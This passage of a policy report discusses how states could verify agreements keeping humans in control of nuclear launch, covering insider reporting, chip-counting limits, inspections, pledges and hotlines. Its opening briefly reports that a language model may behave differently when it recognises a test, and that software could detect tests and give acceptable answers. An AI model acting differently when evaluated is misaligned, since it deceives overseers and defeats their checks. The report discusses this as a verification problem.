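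A language model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest state could also build software to recognise tests and give acceptable answers, though they think this recognition may be difficult. Even if neither happens, a score applies only to conditions like those in the tests, and it can't rule out rare errors.

The two states' sensors also differ, so the host would have to convert each test case into the format its own satellites or radars produce. Only the host knows its sensors well enough to do this, and it could make the cases easier in the process. Sharing false-alarm scores would probably be safer than sharing missed-attack scores, which could show a rival how to get missiles past the system. False-alarm scores would also be more useful to the rival, which has more to fear from a mistaken launch than from its own attack going undetected.

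### People who report breaches

Insiders can reveal information that monitoring equipment can't detect. Most of what the public knows about Perimeter comes from former Soviet officers and engineers, who talked after the Soviet Union collapsed. An agreement could try to get such information sooner by giving insiders a secure way to contact inspectors and protecting those who do. Baker and colleagues consider this one of the few methods states could use almost immediately, but say its effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

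Suppose each person who knows of a violation has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one person reports it is 64% if 50 people know, but only 10% if five do. A state would need many people to build a secret command post, but perhaps only a handful to add a hidden mode to software in an existing one. This is why Baker and colleagues doubt that methods relying on personnel would work well for small-scale uses of AI.

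An insider can also be wrong or lie, as the conflicting accounts of the Soviet automatic trigger show. An insider's report is therefore most useful if inspectors can use it to decide where to look.

### Why counting chips fits badly

Most recent work on verifying AI agreements concerns the largest civilian models. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to monitor, because developers can't build advanced AI without it. Training such a model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, in a data centre that needs a lot of electricity and cooling.

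Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how small a data centre would have to be for inspectors to miss it. They measured size relative to Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Equivalent number of H100 chips | Electricity use | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment that looks too large for the building |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket |
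| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that identifies data centres in satellite images. In its test sample, it found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every one below that. They think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape detection if a state actively tried to hide it.

A missile-warning classifier could need far less computing power than any of these sites provides. Suppose it has 10 million parameters and its developers train it on a billion examples. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per example, or 6 × 10¹⁶ operations in total. A single H100 could do this in a few minutes. Among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the lowest threshold for monitoring a training run is 10²² operations. Even if the rule of thumb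 were too low by a factor of 1,000, training the classifier would take less than a hundredth of that.

Developers of a small classifier could use ordinary processors or gaming hardware, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses, and their methods don't cover it. Lowering the limits far enough to catch a small classifier would mean monitoring ordinary computers worldwide.

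Counting chips is more relevant to large language models, which a defence ministry might use for planning. But the ministry could take a model that a company had already trained and run it on a few machines. Inspectors who had monitored all of the model's training still wouldn't know whether an officer was using it to draft strike options. Soviet engineers designed an automatic launch system with 1980s electronics, so such a system doesn't need AI chips.

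### A rule of two human actions

Suppose two nuclear-armed states agree that every launch order needs two human actions. They must first decide where those actions take place. American missile crews turn keys at the launch site, but Russia's command rockets can fire silo missiles without any action by the missile crews. A rule about launch crews would therefore require Russia to rebuild its system, so the two states apply the rule to the command posts that send the orders.

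They also have to say when the actions take place. Otherwise a president who switched on an automatic system during a crisis could count as one of the two people, even if the system fired days later. The agreement therefore requires two people to each take a separate physical action after a command post receives or prepares an order and before it sends the order on, and it bars equipment from acting for them.

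| Method | What it would establish | What doubt would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and intelligence | Where the known command posts are, and perhaps signs of a secret one | What happens inside them |
| Declarations | Which posts the state admits to, and where people act | Posts or modes that it left out |
| Observed exercises | An order stops if either person refuses | A hidden mode that was off that day |
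| Managed-access visits | The transmitter takes orders only from the two-person panel | Buried cables, and posts that nobody visited |
| Interlocks | The panel can't pass on an order without two actions | Motors on the keys, or a way around the lock |
| Commitments and challenge checks | The software hasn't changed since the last check | Whether it obeyed the rule to begin with, and whether it is the software in use |
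| Shared tests | The software rejects orders with only one action | A secret input that makes it accept them |
| Protected insiders | A violation exists, if someone reports it | Whether silence means compliance, loyalty or fear |

Together, these methods would make cheating riskier, by an amount that depends on where the state cheats. Suppose it has 12 declared command posts and hides a way around the lock in one of them. Inspectors visit three posts a year at random and have a 50% chance of finding the violation when they visit that post. Their chance of finding it is 12.5% each year, or 49% over five years. If 20 people know about the violation and each has a 2% chance of ever reporting it, there is a 33% chance that at least one will. Visits and insiders combined would expose it within five years about 66% of the time.

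If the state instead built a thirteenth, undeclared post, the visits would find nothing and the chance of detection would fall to 33%, plus whatever satellites and spies could add. A new post would probably need more than 20 people, which would raise the chance again.

More visits would help with the declared posts. Daley recalls that in early 1963, during talks on banning all nuclear tests, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Neither figure came from a technical expert, and the talks failed to produce a complete ban. In the example here, seven visits a year instead of three would raise the chance of finding the violation within five years from 49% to 82%, but a government can't calculate which of these is enough.

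A state could also obey the rule for five years and then install a bypass in the first days of a crisis, when it might also refuse visits. The agreement could treat a refusal as a violation in itself, but a rival already afraid of an attack might take the refusal as a sign that one was coming. Interlocks help most here, because removing them from 12 command posts takes work that people might notice or report.

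The agreement also would not improve the warnings that people act on. If two people had believed the false count of 200 missiles in June 1980 and each taken the required action, they would have complied with the agreement.

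## Which agreements states might accept

Verifying a rule that every launch order needs two human actions would bring foreign inspectors into the rooms from which a state can order nuclear war. A government might refuse to let them in even if it were following the rule, because an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance could also show an enemy how to attack.

### Inspections that help an attacker

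Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this problem the transparency-security trade-off and consider it the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state could arm in secret and the other could respond with an attack or an arms race. A deal would spare both of them the cost, but it lasts only if cheating doesn't pay. Leaving out the model's discount for future payoffs, the first state keeps the deal if:

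(*q* + *t* × (1 − *q*)) × *V* ≥ *q* × *G* − *k*

Here *q* is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds within a year, *t* is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that hasn't succeeded, and *k* is the cost of trying. *G* is how much better off the cheating state would be if newly armed than if caught. *V* is the largest reward the other side could offer for compliance. The cheating state loses this reward even if it succeeds, because the model assumes that a state reveals its new weapons to gain bargaining power.

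Suppose *q* is 10%, *k* is 1, *G* is 60 and *V* is 10. The deal then holds only if the chance of detection, *t*, is at least 4/9, or about 44%. But the inspections that raise *t* also improve the inspecting state's prospects in a war. Beyond a certain level of openness, that state would do better to exploit what it had learned than to keep the deal. If that level is too low to give a 44% chance of detection, no deal is possible.

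NC3 is probably one of the worst cases for inspection. In the earlier example, a state had 12 command posts, one of which had a hidden way around the lock. Inspectors who visited that post had a 50% chance of finding it, so they would have to visit 11 posts a year to have a 44% chance overall. By then they would know the layout of nearly every place from which the state could order retaliation, and an enemy could use that information to plan a disarming strike.

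Iraq shows how the trade-off can mislead the inspecting side. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office. The office was responsible for hiding the weapons programmes, but it also guarded Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Coe and Vaynman write that senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Russia or China might likewise keep inspectors out of a command post that contains no forbidden software.

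Negotiators can sometimes reduce the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it couldn't accept them itself. The 1987 treaty relied on more limited inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of the others. Soviet leaders had concluded that their military was resisting inspections mostly to hide bureaucratic waste and incompetence. Secrecy is sometimes less vital than officials claim, though this probably isn't true of the location of a president's emergency bunker.

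Coe and Vaynman chose their cases to cover different periods and weapons. The trade-off appears in all of them, but this doesn't establish how often it was decisive. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must first be open to a deal, and a government that isn't can always cite secrecy as its reason for refusing.

Katzke and Futerman apply the theory to AI and expect limits to work best on technology that inspectors can easily distinguish from civilian products and that isn't closely integrated with a state's other systems. NC3 software meets neither condition. Large warships, by contrast, met the first condition between the world wars. The great powers limited them without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the dockyard.

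Better monitoring technology won't necessarily make states more willing to accept an agreement. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying (2021)* argues that small satellites and AI can make compliance easier to observe, but that the same information can also be used to do harm. A satellite network that could count China's mobile launchers every hour would also help an attacker target them, which would give China another reason to speed up its launch procedures.

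The formula suggests that a state could do without inspections when successful cheating would bring little gain. If it were worth only 20 instead of 60, the deal would hold even if *t* were zero. Automated launch may be close to this case for a state with secure submarines, which has little to gain from it. A frightened state has more to gain. It could also keep its automatic system secret indefinitely, and so might never lose the reward for compliance.

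### Why states wait

States rarely try to agree on limits before anyone has built a system, even though there is less to inspect and less to give up at that stage. In *Controlling Tomorrow*, Canfil (2019) attributes this to secrecy. A state that leads in a new technology hides its work so that rivals can't copy it, but secrecy also makes it hard for each side to judge the other's progress. By the time the leader learns that a rival is close behind, the technology is usually emerging or already in use, and the leader is in a competition it can't win.

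Canfil expects early limits only from unusually far-sighted states that suspect their lead will be short. In an invented example, a state gains 3 points for each year it leads and loses 10 in the arms race that follows. If it expects to lead for ten years, it expects a net gain of 20 and refuses a ban. If its rival is really only two years behind, it ends up 4 points worse off than with a ban. Canfil supports the argument with the histories of weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems, and with data on early agreements since 1850.

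Citing Canfil's later article, *The Opacity Trap: Why States Wait to Govern Emerging Technologies* (2026), Perry World House says states also delay because they want to stay flexible while they are still adopting a technology. It considers such obstacles real but often overstated.

Canfil's argument fits software for tracking submarines better than automated launch. A state that leads in tracking has an advantage to protect and good reason to hide it. A state gains little by being the first to let a computer fire nuclear weapons, so governments have less to lose by ruling it out early.

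### A pledge with agreed definitions

The least demanding agreement would keep the existing promises of human control but settle what the words mean. Some of the groundwork exists in *Brookings' Glossary of artificial intelligence terms (2024)*, which comes from an unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese experts that began in 2019. Each team wrote its own definitions so that readers can see where the two countries use a term differently.

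Breaking Defense (2025) published a proposal for Presidents Trump and Xi to extend the 2024 statement on human control to other nuclear powers and have their officials work out how to implement and verify it. Su and colleagues, writing for SIPRI in October 2025, propose an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. They think no such system is in operation yet, so states would give up little by accepting a ban today. They quote the commander of Russia's missile forces, who said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical".

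States would have to give up more under a ban that is hard to evade. Su and colleagues suggest that such a ban might have to cover every autonomous platform able to carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, since a state could otherwise call its system conventional. Armed forces that want autonomous bombers for conventional war would probably object. Some states without nuclear weapons object to promises of human control for a different reason. They think these promises could make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate.

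The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is the standard example of the risk of relying on pledges. Its members promised never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but the treaty has no inspections. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the programme only in 1992.

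Many critics of arms control conclude that limits nobody can verify restrain only the states that honor them. The Biological Weapons Convention supports this view for weapons that a government badly wants. But the United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969 for its own reasons, so it lost fairly little by complying. An American promise never to build a "dead hand" would be similar, because no administration has wanted one. But if the United States promised not to track Russian or Chinese submarines, it would lose a real military advantage by complying while the others cheated.

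### Warnings, hotlines and exchanges

States can also agree to tell each other about dangerous events without limiting any weapon. The 1971 US-Soviet agreement on accident measures requires each side to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised nuclear use. Each must notify the other immediately of three kinds of event if they could create a risk of nuclear war:

- an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation
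- unidentified objects on its missile-warning system
- signs of interference with that system or its communications

The last clause would arguably cover a warning program that an intruder had corrupted, although its drafters did not have machine learning in mind. The agreement has no end date, but China isn't a party to it. It also leaves each government to judge whether an event is serious enough to report. It was in force during the American false alarm of November 1979, but Brezhnev still wrote to Carter to complain.

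A 1988 agreement requires the United States and Russia to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the planned date, the launch area and the impact area. China and Russia signed a similar agreement in 2009, so China doesn't object to the idea in principle. These notices would also help engineers train warning software, because they identify which launches were tests.

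A notice only works if it reaches the right people. In December 1994 Norway told Russia that it would launch a research rocket, but the message didn't reach the Russian radar crew, who raised an alarm when the rocket went up the following month. Hotlines can fail too. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

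Su and colleagues nonetheless suggest hotlines for incidents involving AI, particularly between India and Pakistan. They point to the Moscow-Washington hotline of 1963 and a US-Russian link for cyber incidents agreed in 2013. They also want rules for risky encounters, modelled on a 1972 US-Soviet agreement about incidents at sea. These rules would govern how an AI-equipped ship or drone behaves near another country's forces, without regulating its software.

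In September 2026, American and Chinese experts warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, according to *AsiaOne's US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks (2026)*. They urged both governments to prepare for this. *Brookings' Advancing human control of military AI*, written by an American and a Chinese author and from the same month, discusses steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. A hotline seems well suited to the experts' scenario because the accused government may be the only one that can quickly say what its software was doing, although it would give the same explanation if it were lying.

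In CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (May 2026), Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler call for American and Chinese specialists to discuss in concrete terms how to implement human control. To critics who think talks reward Beijing, they reply that diplomacy can also carry firm warnings. To those who expect an agreement to constrain the United States more than China, they concede that China has a poor record on earlier commitments, including a 2015 cybersecurity deal, but argue that an established American policy on military AI lets its diplomats negotiate with confidence. The second reply isn't very convincing, especially as a case for agreeing to limits rather than just holding talks, because a clear American policy doesn't reveal whether China is cheating.

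*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that technical experts from both countries meet regularly to share how they test AI models and reduce risks, without negotiations or concessions. MacCarthy and Schonander see the 2024 statement on human control as a precedent, because each government had its own reasons for restraint and they negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. They also warn that it matters who attends, citing a May 2024 meeting in Geneva where the United States sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

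Their proposal is about AI models in general. For missile warning, officials could discuss how to test for rare events or shared faults without disclosing their own error rates. Perry World House notes that commercial AI has made many standards and testing practices partly public, so an agreement could refer to those instead of classified programmes. In November 2026, Perry World House launched a project to find measures that Beijing, Washington and other nuclear powers might accept. An exchange could still help a rival build better software, which would be welcome if it prevented false alarms but less so if it also improved the rival's targeting.

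### Inspected limits

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, took effect in 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, but the host could cover them to hide their design and did not have to open its command posts.

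Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, recounts that Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency arrangements in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine. Russia said at the time that it would keep to the numerical limits and continue sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (Rakotoarimanga, 2026) describes it as the last binding transparency framework for Russian and American strategic nuclear forces. Perry World House lists Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's build-up among the main reasons nobody replaced it.

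Russia dropped the intrusive inspections but kept sending the notices, which demanded little of it. A limit on NC3 verified by inspections would face the same political risks and expose far more sensitive secrets. It would also need to include China, which has never accepted inspections of its nuclear forces under a treaty like New START.

| Agreement | What each side gives up | What it learns | How it could fail |
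|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge with agreed definitions | The option of openly automating launch | What its rival means by human control | A state cheats in secret |
| Notifications, hotlines and exchanges on testing | Some secrecy about launches, incidents and methods | Its rival's account of a strange event | A message gets lost, nobody answers, or the account is false |
| Inspected limits | Secrecy about command posts and the freedom to alter them | Whether people really control launch orders at the posts it visits | A state ends inspections, hides a post, or uses what it saw to plan an attack |

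### Making retaliation safer

Most of these proposals restrict how a state uses software but don't reduce its fear of a disarming strike. In the earlier comparison of attack and accident, a state that put its yearly chance of being attacked at 1% found automation worthwhile, because halving that chance outweighed a 0.1% chance of a mistaken launch. An agreement that didn't mention automation could still change this result by lowering the chance of attack. If that chance fell to 0.15%, automation could reduce it by only 0.075 percentage points, which is less than the added risk of a mistaken launch.

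A ban on cyberattacks against NC3 could work this way. The 1989 US-Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities is a partial precedent, and Su and colleagues also suggest it as a model for rules on AI. In it, each side promised that its forces would not interfere in peacetime with the other's command networks in ways that could injure people or damage equipment.

Each state would monitor a cyberattack ban by searching its own networks, so it wouldn't have to reveal its secrets. This avoids the trade-off between verification and secrecy, but the evidence could still be ambiguous. An intruder who is only spying may leave the same traces as one preparing an attack, and the intruder might work for a third country. Intelligence agencies would also be reluctant to give up access that might warn them of a rival's launch preparations. Where a command network serves both nuclear and conventional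 forces, a ban would protect a valuable target in a conventional war, and a government might sign but keep its access to the network in case it needed it. Even so, a ban would give officials who oppose such operations an argument against them, and combining it with a hotline would give an accused state a chance to explain.

Limits on missile defence would address another fear and be easier to monitor. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, as amended in 1974, allowed the United States and the Soviet Union one site each with up to 100 interceptors. Satellites could observe the sites and their large radars. The United States left the treaty in 2002, and its Golden Dome plan would expand its defences. China and Russia would probably value a new limit more than any promise about software, so Washington would want a lot in return.

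Protecting submarines is harder. Su and colleagues propose rules of safe conduct for underwater drones, building on a voluntary 2014 code for encounters at sea that China, France, Russia and the United States have joined. These rules could prevent collisions, but a drone could follow them while tracking a submarine. A limit on tracking itself would do more to reassure a state that fears for its submarines, but inspectors would struggle to tell a drone that maps the seabed from one that hunts submarines.

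### Whether rivals want a deal

Some critics think advocates of such agreements misunderstand America's rivals. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia want to overturn the existing order, not stabilise it. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) starts from AI's potential to greatly increase a state's power, which is why states are investing so much in it.

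Trachtenberg's argument is strongest against limits that would preserve an American advantage and weaker against measures to prevent accidents, because even a government that wants to change the world order would not want a faulty program to start a nuclear war. The Soviet Union signed the accident measures agreement in 1971 although it shared few American aims. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, states have reached arms control agreements in tense periods as well as calmer ones.

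Political uncertainty may make formal agreements more likely. *New Books Network's Enemies in Agreement* describes a 2026 book in which Vaynman finds that states facing upheaval, such as a change of leadership, sometimes turn to such agreements as a hedge. Those that previously relied on informal understandings tend to choose light monitoring, while those that expected deception risk agreements with intensive verification. The United States and China look closer to the first group, since their 2024 statement on human control is informal and neither has inspected the other's nuclear forces. If the pattern holds for AI, a launch-notification agreement or a version of the 1971 clauses on warning systems would suit them better than inspectors in a command post.
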